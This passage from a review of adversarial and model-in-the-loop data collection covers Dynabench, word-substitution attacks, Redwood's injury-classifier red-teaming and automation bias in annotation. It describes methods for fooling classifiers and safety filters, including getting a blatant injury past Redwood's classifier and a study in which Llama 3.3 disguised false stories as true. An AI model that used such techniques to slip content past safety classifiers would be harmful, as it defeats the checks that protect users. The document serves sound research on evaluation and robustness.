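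However, the more a worker knows about one model, the more closely they can fit an example to it. If a worker adjusts a statement only until the model's answer changes, the statement is probably close to that model's decision boundary, and another model may well classify it correctly. None of these projects compared workers who saw different amounts of feedback, so the size of this effect is unknown.

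### Weaknesses of one model or of many

Bartolo and colleagues measured how much their questions depended on the particular model. They retrained each of the three models ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples. The original models had answered none of the test questions exactly right, because workers had to write questions the models got wrong. The retrained copies exactly answered 12% of the questions written against BiDAF, 19% of those written against BERT and 16% of those written against RoBERTa. So only a modest share of the failures were accidents of a single training run.

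The photograph questions show a larger difference, but it is harder to interpret. The model that the workers had faced scored 10% on the test set, while a retrained model of the same design scored 27%, about the same as most other designs. Sheng and colleagues suggest that workers had partly fitted their questions to the one model. Another explanation they offer is that they had chosen the best version of every model except the original using similar questions from the same collection. A third possibility is that the retrained model gained little real ability, since giving the most common answer for each type of question also scores 27%.

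Picking a copy of the model at random for each try seems to have worked for *Adversarial NLI*, at least in finding weaknesses that the copies shared. A RoBERTa model with the same training as the workers' targets scored 19.3% on the second round's test set, and its third-round counterpart scored 20.4% on the third round's, both well below chance. BERT, trained on none of the new data, scored 28.9% on the second round's test set, higher than RoBERTa, although it was the weaker model on the standard tests. The failures thus carried over better to copies than to a different design, which is an argument for using several designs at once, as Kiela and colleagues did with two designs in a fourth round.

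Another way to increase variety is to update the model. In *Beat the AI*, each model stayed the same throughout its collection. That made the three success rates easier to compare, but workers could keep reusing a trick that worked. Retraining between rounds fixes some of the weaknesses workers have found, so they have to look for new ones. In samples of 500 validated failures per round, Nie and colleagues found that 38% involved numbers, dates or ages in the first round, 32% in the second and far fewer in the third. The drop can't be due entirely to the new model, because most Wikipedia articles give dates in the first line and the third round also drew on other sources.

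Kiela and colleagues warn that when models are retrained between rounds, workers may concentrate so much on the newest weakness that later models lose abilities gained in earlier rounds. They therefore recommend testing every new model on the examples from all rounds.

### Dynabench and its successors

Building a live loop takes a lot of programming, and Dynabench was meant to provide one for everybody. Facebook's AI researchers launched the platform in 2020, and a year later Facebook AI (2021) invited outsiders to request their own tasks. The platform began with natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Volunteers could write examples on the website, and researchers could connect Mechanical Turk workers to the same system. For hate speech, the researchers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. Kiela and colleagues expected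 expert linguists to become essential on other tasks too, as crowd workers found fewer failures.

At first, adding a task to the platform took months. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short configuration file. The file specifies what the worker enters, what the model returns and how to decide whether the model was wrong. The system can require an exact match, set a threshold for word overlap, as in *Beat the AI*, or ask the worker to judge, as Sheng and colleagues did. Researchers who set up a task on the public site had to find and pay their own workers. Thrush and colleagues report that, by the time of their paper, 5,595 crowd workers had taken part and the platform had collected 559,229 examples.

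The industry consortium MLCommons later took over Dynabench and merged it with DataPerf, a series of competitions on dataset quality. The platform's uses broadened to include *Adversarial Nibbler*, a public competition that asked people for harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures, described in a 2024 paper of the same name. Another competition used Dynabench only to receive and rank language models, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). MLCommons' undated page *Data-centric ML* names Dynabench as the group's platform and lists a sustainable funding model among its goals. *Adversarial NLI*, *Beat the AI* and the photograph project all found their workers on Mechanical Turk, so since September 2026 a revived project would also have to recruit elsewhere.

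Live checks like the one for *Humanity's Last Exam* continue outside Dynabench, with much stronger models. For *WorldBench* (2026), a set of difficult questions about images, annotators had to run each question on four leading models before submitting it, and at least one model had to answer incorrectly. On the same screen, they could use a language model such as GPT-5 to suggest facts about the image or improve the wording.

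Requiring at least one of four models to fail keeps the work feasible, but it is a weak filter because a question can pass even if three of the models answer it correctly. If each model independently got 10% of an annotator's questions wrong, 34% of the questions would pass, compared with one in 10,000 if all four models had to fail. Real models share many weaknesses, so the true difference is smaller.

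## Altering an existing text until the model fails

A worker can edit a text whose correct label the researchers already know, such as a film review that its author rated one star, instead of writing a new text. If the edit preserves the meaning, the label still holds, and a changed prediction is an error by the model. In practice, many edits that change a prediction also change the meaning.

Some projects use the original only as a starting point. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) had some Dynabench workers edit real reviews because people who write from scratch may find a trick and keep repeating it. Kiela and colleagues report that these workers generally made substantial changes. The edited sentences were closer to real reviews in length and vocabulary than sentences written from scratch. But edits that large can reverse the sentiment, so the original's label could not be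 relied on, and five other workers labeled each sentence.

### Replacing single words

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) set workers a much stricter task. Workers could replace single words in a film review but not add or delete any, and they had to preserve the sentiment and grammar and keep the style natural. Programs such as TextFooler work under similar limits, so the researchers could compare people and programs on the same 170 reviews. The target was a RoBERTa model that classified 93.8% of test reviews correctly.

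The 43 Mechanical Turk workers practised first. They fooled the model 80% of the time when they wrote their own reviews, and changed its prediction 86% of the time when they could replace words in existing reviews with anything they liked. When they had to preserve the sentiment and the grammar, the figure fell to 49%. Researchers with experience in language processing did even worse.

After each change, the screen showed the model's new confidence and used colours to mark the words that mattered most to the prediction. One review said it "boggles the mind" that big stars had appeared in "one of the dullest movies" the reviewer had ever seen. A worker changed "boggles" to "amazes" and "dullest" to "simplest", and the model's prediction switched from negative to positive. Readers still rated the edited review 1.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), so the model's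 new prediction was wrong.

Many of the other successes were not errors by the model, because the edits had not preserved the review's sentiment. Mozes and colleagues had separate raters judge the sentiment of the edited reviews, and counted it as preserved if the average rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original label. They did the same for reviews edited by four programs that search for replacement words in different ways.

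| | Prediction changed | Sentiment preserved, among these | Both (product) | Model queries per sentiment-preserving success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 49% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

The products are approximate because the researchers left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3. By this measure, the workers did worse than all four programs, though only slightly worse than two. Among the edits that kept the sentiment, most comparisons showed no reliable difference in how natural the reviews sounded.

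Mozes and colleagues emphasise the last column, where people look far more efficient, but the count leaves out the queries needed to colour the words. Measuring each word's influence takes one query per word, so a 200-word review needs about 200 queries before the first edit. Workers also spent an average of 111 minutes on their four reviews, with a very wide spread. The researchers had expected the task to take under an hour and paid $12.40 for it, which at the average speed is about $6.70 an hour. Needing few queries helps when a model's owner limits or charges for them, but otherwise thousands of queries may well cost less than paying someone for half an hour's work.

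### Changing the prediction but not the meaning

The model was right about most reviews, so the most reliable way to change its prediction was to change the sentiment. The screen also showed workers whether they were getting closer to fooling the model, but not whether the review had kept its original sentiment. Suppose a worker replaces "dreadful" with "weak", then "uneven", then "unusual". The model's confidence that the review is negative might fall each time, so each change would look like progress, even after readers had stopped finding the review negative.

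The percentages fit this explanation. Of the edited reviews that failed to change the prediction, 90% kept their original sentiment, compared with 58% of those that succeeded. These figures imply that workers changed the sentiment of about 26% of all reviews. The prediction changed for about 80% of those, but for only 38% of the reviews that kept their sentiment. So when a worker broke the rule by changing a review's sentiment, the model usually predicted the new sentiment correctly, and the screen showed this as a success.

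Let s be the share of edits that change the sentiment, a the chance that the prediction changes when the sentiment does, and b the chance that it changes when the sentiment stays the same. The share of apparent failures that are real is then

(1 − s)b / ((1 − s)b + sa).

With the figures above, this gives the observed 58%, apart from rounding. If a better model misclassified only 10% of the edits that kept the sentiment, and the workers behaved as before, the share would drop to 26%. Asking workers to change the prediction without changing the meaning therefore works less well as models improve, even if the workers are no more careless.

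Keeping the sentiment is also easier than keeping the meaning. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in the review about big stars, which reverses the sentence, yet readers rated the review 1.0, the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of the text was clearly negative. In *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, You and Lowd (2022) cite a study in which 90% of automated attacks changed the meaning or confused human readers. The 93% for TextFooler may be so much better partly because a long review can keep its overall sentiment even when a few sentences change meaning.

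### Rewriting whole sentences

In *A Game for Crowdsourcing Adversarial Examples for False Information Detection* (2022), Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky let players reword entire tweets containing false claims about Covid-19. Players had to make a detector rate the tweets as probably true, usually with at least 70% confidence, without changing the claim. The 17 players succeeded in 80 of the 125 attempts analysed. The researchers checked the edits by hand and removed only two of the original 130 because the information had changed.

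One likely reason for this much better record is that the detector was a simple model based on word frequencies. Players could often raise its rating sharply by changing "coronavirus" to "covid19", without changing the claim. The players also had a background in IT and knew about false-information detection, and the researchers describe them as disciplined. But the check may have been lenient. One of the paper's examples of a useful edit changes "Cure for Corona Virus" to "Treatment for #covid19!", although a treatment need not be a cure.

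The game also automatically limited the number of single-character changes to 70% of the original tweet's length. This stops players from replacing the whole tweet, but it doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same, because deleting "not" and a space takes four changes and reverses a claim. Cegin and colleagues call their manual checks a bottleneck.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared people with a language model at rewriting personal stories to fool a classifier that could tell truthful stories from made-up ones with 78% accuracy. The researchers chose stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. A person or the language model had up to ten attempts per story to make a truthful one look made-up or a made-up one look truthful. Each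 rewrite had to keep the meaning and stay within 20 words of the original length, and the rewriter saw the classifier's confidence after each attempt.

People succeeded about half the time, whether they were making true stories look false or false stories look true. The language model, Llama 3.3, made 91% of false stories look true but only 4% of true stories look false. People changed their stories in opposite ways depending on the goal. For example, they used more words about thinking to make a true story look false, and fewer to make a false one look true. Llama's rewrites shifted in the same direction whichever goal it had. Even when the researchers asked Llama only for a paraphrase and didn't mention deception, 35% of the false stories passed as true, compared with 54% on its first deliberate attempt. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and did best of three open models, so these results are weak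 evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

Readers of a rewritten story can't see whether the events happened, so the original label is valid only if the content stays the same. Pfründer and colleagues had 349 other people rate how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. People's rewrites as a group scored lower than the originals, and the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated ones, or 24%, before calculating the success rates. They dropped none of Llama's for this reason but had already excluded 52 of its 330 sequences because each contained a rewrite that was too short.

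The 24% is not a count of stories with a changed meaning, because the researchers were correcting a difference between groups. The test is also loose, since a rewrite can fit a three-sentence summary and still alter every detail that the summary leaves out. Still, the result agrees with the film reviews, where people also preserved the content less reliably than programs did. (Pfründer and colleagues summarise the film-review study as finding that people's edits stayed valid more often, but its own figures for sentiment show the opposite.)

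### Highlighted words and suggested replacements

A common way to help editors is to highlight the words that influence the model most. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) re-examined the film reviews to see how workers had used this highlighting. Workers showed almost no tendency to replace the most influential words first (a correlation of −0.05), although those who replaced more influential words fooled the model somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26). Most of the fall in the model's confidence came early, and edits after about the sixth round achieved little on average. The task required at least fifteen rounds, so much of the required work was probably wasted.

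In the same analysis, words that express sentiment made up 22.9% of the words people replaced and 16.5% to 21.8% of those the programs replaced, but only the difference from the program with the lowest percentage was statistically significant. The analysis covered only edits that kept the sentiment, so it can't show how the other edits went wrong.

In the game with false tweets, a player could give up a point for a hint that highlighted the word that mattered most. Less successful players often changed only the highlighted words and ran out of options, while the best players reworded the phrases around them. The hints may not have caused this difference, since weaker players probably needed more of them.

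Highlighting seems to have been more useful to expert quiz writers. For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited people who write questions for Quizbowl, a competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues that get easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The writers drafted and revised their own questions, but the answer had to stay the same. The screen showed the model's five best guesses, where in the question it first answered correctly, and the words that had influenced it most.

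In one example, a writer drafted a question whose answer was Johannes Brahms. The draft mentioned Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who had shown Brahms some music, and the model answered correctly at once. The writer saw that Pohl's name appeared in the Wikipedia article on Brahms, so they described him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein instead, and the model guessed Chopin. The model still identified Brahms from the next clue, "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", so the writer gave the title in German, which a person who knows the piece can still recognise.

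People could still answer the questions. In a test with 60 of the new questions and 60 ordinary championship questions, experienced players answered 90% of the new ones and 84% of the ordinary ones correctly, and they answered the new ones earlier. The writers had advantages over the film-review workers. They knew from experience what players could answer, and the answer to a quiz question doesn't shift gradually as the wording changes. They could also submit a question that had failed to fool the model, so they had less reason to spoil a good one.

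Highlighting worked best when it led straight to a word the model depended on. One writer's question about conic sections listed the ellipse and the parabola, and the search-based model had relied on both words. The writer replaced them with a formula, and the model answered "sphere". (The edit introduced a mistake, since the formula gives a cone's volume and the question calls it an area.) Another writer, working against a neural network, repeatedly changed the highlighted words without success and gave up. Some writers said the most useful thing they learned was which of their clues were so common that the model already recognized them. Wallace and colleagues had no comparison group working without highlighting, so they could not measure how much it helped.

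You and Lowd let people work with the output of an attacking program. The program picks the words to change and lists possible replacements, and the editor chooses from the lists or types something better. In one film review, the program had changed "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer" to "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer", apparently because "blue" can mean sad. A person changed it to "Pabst cheap beer", which makes more sense and also made the model switch from positive to negative. The model had been only 62% confident in its original prediction, so the prediction was easy to change.

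They compared this method with three others: the program alone, editing with only the model's prediction, and editing with highlighted words. Editing with only the prediction had the lowest success rate, while people with either kind of help came close to the program's rate and wrote more natural sentences. But the two researchers had made and rated all 532 examples themselves, and had not yet run the planned study with about 54 participants.

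### Redwood's rewriting tool

The clearest measurements of such help come from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to stop a story-writing model from adding injuries to a story. Each text had three sentences and a fourth that continued them, and the classifier scored how likely the fourth was to introduce an injury. Contractors, mostly from the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Surge, rewrote texts whose fourth sentence introduced an injury until the score fell below a threshold. They could change the plot freely, as long as the fourth sentence still introduced an injury.

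The tool highlighted influential words. When a contractor clicked on a word, it also listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. In a smaller experiment, Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to find a failure with and without the tool. They did this for both the original classifier and one they had retrained on earlier failures.

| Average minutes per failure (95% confidence interval) | Without the tool | With the tool |
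|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After retraining | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The tool saved contractors about a third of their time before the model was retrained and about two-fifths afterward, though the intervals are too wide to show that it had become more helpful. Retraining roughly doubled the time the work took, with or without the tool. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

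The tool's suggestions can change a text's meaning. In a session that the paper reproduces, the original text was about searching a hundred bodies in a building and scored 67%. In 15 minutes, the editor lowered the score to 6.6%, relying heavily on the suggestions. The editor then added a clause about finding a survivor, and the score rose to 11%. More suggestions lowered it to 0.6%, and another manual change raised it to 7.2%. The final version scored 0.2%, but the narrator was now "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", and it was no longer clear whether anyone had been hurt.

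The training data suggest that this was a common problem. The tool's instructions said that the correct label "should still clearly be a Yes", yet labellers found an injury in only 62% of the rewrites made with it, compared with 46% of the examples contractors wrote without it. The figure rose to 84% in the later test set, but a misunderstanding with the vendor meant that labellers could not choose "Unsure", and they marked many borderline texts "Yes". The rise is therefore poor evidence that contractors had become better at keeping the injury.

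Even the confirmed failures were mostly mild or indirect. In one, John tells Sara that if he wounds a man, he will send her a message about the weather, and the last sentence is his text about snow. A reader can infer the injury, but the sentence doesn't mention it. One of the researchers used the same tool for about an hour and got a far more blatant case past the classifier. Its last sentence begins "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and then digresses into a list of military suggestions.

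Ziegler and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the researchers' different rules of thumb for finding failures, and they conclude that people who do this work need better training. The difference also limits what the doubled search times can show. The failures these contractors knew how to find had become harder to reach, but someone with another approach might still find a serious one quickly.

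## Approving, altering or rejecting suggested examples

People who edit a text still have to find a change that will fool the model. A program can do more of that search by choosing or writing examples for people to judge. In the narrowest version, workers only say whether the model's answer to a chosen input is right.

### Confirming or rejecting the model's answer

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, considered this a more realistic role for people than the unaided search in *Beat the Machine*. Their example is again a classifier that confidently labels light-furred dogs as cats. It was trained only on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats, so it may rely on colour alone. Someone who finds one such error should then check more white dogs, a step that the researchers' method automates.

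The method takes the inputs that the model has confidently put in one important class, such as "cat", and sorts them into groups with short descriptions, for instance pictures that contain certain patches of colour and texture. It favours groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence scores. It then chooses which group to draw the next input from.

This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. A gambler with a limited number of plays has to divide them between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better. Here each group is a machine and each error is a payout. In the experiments, an error was worth 1 and a check cost up to 0.2, with long texts costing more than short ones. The program checks one input from every group and then always picks the group with the highest value of

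ū + √(2 ln N / n),

where ū is the average value of the checks in that group, n is their number, and N is the number of checks in all groups. The second term is large for groups that the program has hardly tried. The table shows an invented case after 30 checks.

| Group | Checks | Errors found | Average value | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White chihuahuas | 15 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
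| Brown dogs | 10 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| White cats | 5 | 0 | −0.20 | 1.17 | 0.97 |

The program takes the next picture from the brown dogs. The chihuahuas have produced more errors per check, but the program has checked the brown dogs less often, so its estimate of their error rate is less certain. The actual rule also gives older results less weight as a group runs out, because each check removes an input and changes the share of errors among the rest.

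In the experiment with real pictures, the program kept choosing the brown dogs, and it chose white chihuahuas until none were left. It rarely chose white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. When it could check a fifth of the inputs, its choices came closer to the best possible sequence than random sampling or picking the least confident answers did. It also beat two methods that used the classifier's training data to find the most unfamiliar inputs.

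The method works only if errors cluster and the available features reveal the clusters. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge, it can do no better than a blind search. For three of their four datasets, they produced the errors by leaving whole subgroups out of the training data, so the errors were bound to cluster. They also used the datasets' existing labels rather than answers from crowd workers, whom they mention only as a future option, with several labels per input to offset mistakes. The program can choose only from an existing collection. It would find a page about hatred of dwarves if the collection contained one, but it could not suggest looking for such a page elsewhere.

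### An assistant that writes questions

A generative model can suggest examples that are not in any collection. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, gave such an annotation assistant to workers on Mechanical Turk, who had to write five questions about a Wikipedia passage and mark the answers. With the assistant, a worker went through these steps:

1. Highlight an answer in the passage.
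2. Press "Generate Question" to see a question that the highlighted words should answer.
3. Keep the question, edit it or its answer, ask for another, or ignore the assistant and write one.
4. In the adversarial settings, see how a question-answering model answers the result.

The passage about the mill at Harnby says that it burned down on 5 May 1911 and reopened on 5 May 1913. A worker who highlights the second date might get the suggestion "When did Ada Collis reopen the mill?" This question is too easy because it repeats the passage's words. The worker could change it to "On what date did the mill's two idle years end?"

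The assistant was BART, a language model that the researchers had trained to write a question for a given passage and answer. They trained one version on SQuAD, one on AdversarialQA (the questions that workers had written for *Beat the AI*) and one on both. Workers tried to fool a separate model, ELECTRA, which was then the best question-answering model on Dynabench.

BART can write many questions for the same answer, and Bartolo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which to show first:

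- **Likely suggestions** are the questions to which BART assigns the highest probability. They tend to be simple and well formed.
- **Model-fooling suggestions** are those for which ELECTRA's answer has the least word overlap with the highlighted one.
- **Model-uncertain suggestions** are those that ELECTRA answers with the least confidence.

ELECTRA's answer also differs from the highlighted answer when a question makes no sense, so the model-fooling suggestions include many bad questions. The researchers expected this, but hoped that even a faulty question would give workers a better starting point than a sound one that ELECTRA could easily answer.

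The researchers compared twenty settings. Two had no assistant, one with standard and one with adversarial collection. Three added an assistant trained on SQuAD to standard collection, one for each way of choosing suggestions. Nine added an assistant to adversarial collection, one for each combination of the three training sets and the three ways of choosing suggestions. In the last six, the assistant suggested an answer as well as a question, and a worker could accept both. The researchers assigned workers to settings at random, paid the same base rate in all of them, and collected 2,000 validated examples in each. In the adversarial settings, workers earned a bonus for each validated failure but could also submit questions that ELECTRA answered correctly.

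### Faster work and more failures

The table gives eight of the twenty settings. The first column lists the assistant's training data and the kind of suggestion for settings that had an assistant.

| Setting | Median seconds per example | Validated model error rate | Seconds per validated failure, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 |
| Standard; SQuAD, model-fooling | 55.6 | 4.02% | 1,760 |
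| Adversarial, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Adversarial; AdversarialQA, likely | 54.2 | 3.09% | 2,458 |
| Adversarial; AdversarialQA, model-fooling | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 |
| Adversarial with answer suggestions; AdversarialQA, likely | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 |
| Adversarial with answer suggestions; AdversarialQA, model-fooling | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |
| Adversarial with answer suggestions; both datasets, model-fooling | 56.3 | 9.53% | 785 |

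The last column differs from the quotient of the two before it. Dividing 61.5 seconds by 1.86% gives about 55 minutes, but the published figure is 81. A likely reason is that the time per example is a median, which a few very slow examples hardly affect.

Without help, workers trying to fool ELECTRA produced one validated failure in about 54 questions. The best assisted setting raised that rate fivefold, and the fastest cut the median time by 37%. Bartolo and colleagues report these two gains together in their summary, but they come from different settings. One setting came close to both. With answer suggestions and model-fooling questions from the assistant trained on AdversarialQA, workers were 28% faster than without help, and 9.46% of their questions were validated failures.

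Most of the time saved came from the suggested answers. With suggested questions alone, the adversarial settings took between 53.6 and 72.1 seconds per example, so some were slower than working without an assistant. Adding suggested answers made all six comparable settings faster and raised the validated error rate in five of them. This may be because BART had written questions in advance for answers that a program had picked out. When workers accepted one of those answers, the system had more questions from which to choose the hardest.

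The workers in the second row of the table did not see ELECTRA's answers and earned nothing extra for fooling it, yet their validated error rate was more than twice that of unaided workers who were trying to fool it. Using a program to choose the suggestions therefore raised the error rate more than telling people to look for failures and paying them for finding them.

### The most failures did not make the best training data

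Bartolo and colleagues trained a new copy of ELECTRA on each set of 2,000 examples and tested it on several datasets. The next table compares adversarial collection without an assistant to the three settings that used answer suggestions and an assistant trained on AdversarialQA. The BERT and RoBERTa tests contain questions that workers wrote to beat those models for *Beat the AI*. The last column gives the average over twelve other question-answering datasets.

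| Suggestions | Validated model error rate | F1, BERT test | F1, RoBERTa test | F1, twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86% | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Likely | 5.63% | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Model-uncertain | 7.80% | 38.9 | 30.6 | 56.3 |
| Model-fooling | 9.46% | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

Among the assisted settings, the one with the fewest failures produced the best model on the BERT test, and the one with the most produced the worst. The validated failures make up only a small part of each training set, about 113 examples with likely suggestions and 189 with model-fooling ones. The other 1,800 or so examples probably matter more, and they may be worse when the suggestions are odd.

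The pattern does not hold consistently across the five pairs of adversarial settings that differ only in whether workers saw likely or model-fooling suggestions. Likely suggestions did better in four of the five pairs on the BERT test, but in only two on the RoBERTa test. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The results still show that a project can't choose a design for training data by its failure rate alone.

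The gains on the BERT and RoBERTa tests also come partly from the assistant's training data. An assistant trained on AdversarialQA suggests questions like those earlier workers wrote for that collection, and both tests come from the same collection. When the assistant was trained only on SQuAD, adversarial collection gave scores between 27.7 and 31.1 on the BERT test, below the 34.2 that workers reached without help.

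On the twelve other datasets, no setting with the assistant scored higher than adversarial workers without it. This gap mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed 2,000 ordinary SQuAD questions into each training set. Likely suggestions then scored 59.7 on those datasets, against 60.1 without an assistant, and still scored higher on the BERT test, at 43.4 against 34.1. If a project can add ordinary examples, using the assistant therefore lowers scores on other datasets only slightly.

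### What workers did with the suggestions

Workers could use the assistant as often as they liked, or not at all. On average, they asked for 0.67 suggestions per example when it offered likely questions and 0.87 when it offered model-fooling ones. The average was 0.91 with answer suggestions and 0.73 without them, so in the latter case workers wrote at least 27% of examples without asking for a suggestion.

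Bartolo and colleagues don't report how many suggestions workers approved unchanged, edited or rejected, so readers can't tell how much the workers contributed. A rate of 9.46% could mean people turned rough suggestions into good questions, or that they picked out the sound ones from a list a program had already sorted by difficulty. In the second case, a developer might do better to have the program produce far more questions and pay people only to check them.

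In Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues' *WANLI* (2022), the language model GPT-3 wrote sentence pairs for natural language inference, imitating MNLI examples for which a model's predictions had fluctuated during training. Two Mechanical Turk workers labelled each new pair, and could make small changes to it or discard it if it was offensive or needed a lot of work. Of the 118,724 pairs they reviewed, 90.87% went into the dataset, and 3.54% of those contained a revision.

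The second figure understates how much people edited. Liu and colleagues dropped a pair if either worker discarded it, but kept a revision only if both revised the pair. If each worker had independently changed 19% of the pairs, both would have changed only 3.6%. The researchers also wanted revisions to be small, because workers who rewrite freely may bring back the habits that made earlier datasets predictable.

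*MER-Bench* (2026) shows how much the share of suggestions kept can vary. To build this dataset of memes paired with less upsetting ways of looking at them, people checked, revised or rejected language models' drafts. Of 6,695 candidates, 3,117 (47%) remained. The rest were dropped for several reasons, including duplication and memes that didn't suit the task, so the figure is weak evidence of the drafts' quality. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that suggestions are good either, since careless reviewers would also produce one.

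### Approving without checking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. One of its examples is an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) with 2,784 crowd workers from Prolific. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that was correct "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure really was correct. The researchers prepared the figures by hand to control the mistakes.

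Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of the wrong figures that they had to check against the definitions at the bottom of the screen.

Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was about the same as that of the others (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no consistent difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody can save work by approving. The experiment had no group that worked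 without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better without them.

In a project that collects model failures, lenient approval does the most damage when the suggested questions appear to fool the model. Suppose that 20% of an assistant's questions are faulty, and that the question-answering model disagrees with the intended answer on 80% of the faulty questions and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 100 questions, the model then appears to fail on 16 faulty questions and 4 sound ones, so 80% of the apparent failures come from faulty questions. If reviewers keep every sound question and catch 82% of the faulty ones, 42% of the questions they approve are still faulty. If they catch only 31%, 73% are faulty. These rates are invented or borrowed from another task, but the example shows why a project that offers such suggestions needs separate verifiers, as *Models in the Loop*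 had.

### Anchoring on the model's answer

A suggestion may pull people's judgments towards it even when they check it conscientiously, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 crowd workers who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Five workers labelled each excerpt. Some worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

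A majority of the workers agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels on the New York excerpts when they worked without suggestions, and with 81% to 87% when they were given suggestions. All five workers agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and with 38% when the form highlighted them. The suggestions did not save time, though assisted workers spent some of the extra seconds rating them. Most assisted groups reported more confidence in their work.

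Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels, using an average F1 score based on matching labels instead of matching words. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Its own labels were the same in both comparisons, so it looked more accurate in the second because the workers who saw its suggestions had chosen labels closer to its own.

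If a worker would have labelled an input differently but adopts the model's answer after seeing it, the model's failure looks like a success. Asking people only to confirm or reject the model's answer is especially risky for this reason. It would be safer to ask for their own label and have a program compare it with the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their speakers, similarly shows annotators the model's output only after they have made their own judgment.

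Some of the changes towards the model's answers may have been improvements, however. In *WhoSaidIt*, an expert reviewed texts that people and the model had labelled differently. People's original labels were mostly right, but for many categories they had missed about half of the texts that deserved the label. The model had correctly labelled several of the texts they missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Because the sample consisted of disagreements, it exaggerates how much people overlook in general. Still, showing the model's answer after annotators have given their own lets them correct oversights and leaves a record of their first answers.

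### Sameness and lost difficulty

If every worker starts with suggestions from the same assistant, their examples may also become more alike. Bartolo and colleagues tried to prevent this by having BART choose its words partly at random, because its most probable questions were too similar. The validated error rate, which they treat as an indicator of diversity, is a poor one, because a hundred versions of one trick would raise it as much as a hundred different tricks. The lower scores on the twelve other datasets are consistent with a loss of variety but don't prove it. However, in a study of 11 industry practitioners, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, found that suggested prompts for red teaming led people to new ideas even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely.

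Reviewers may also fail to notice that suggested questions are too easy. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP asks questions that require steps such as counting or subtraction. The new versions included both new questions and slight edits to questions or passages, which test whether a model still answers correctly after the change. Sixteen language-processing researchers compared the generated items with the human-written originals without being told which were which. In four of six categories, they judged a larger share of the generated items valid than of the originals.

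All five language models in the study nevertheless scored higher on the generated questions. On DROP, OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 score of 74.3 on the human questions and 90.9 on the generated ones. On CondaQA, the gaps were mostly smaller, but the models' ranking changed. GPT-4o came last of the five on the human questions, with 69.8% correct, and first on the generated ones, with 84.1%. The samples were small, so chance may explain part of the reordering.

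Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items followed the guidelines more closely because they were simpler, while people interpreted the rules more freely and made their own additions. Another explanation for DROP is that its original writers had to produce questions that the model BiDAF could not answer, while GPT-4 Turbo did not, so the comparison is partly between adversarial and standard collection. CondaQA is better evidence that something is lost when a language model writes the questions, and the loss there was smaller for most models.

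## What the instructions say and what they change

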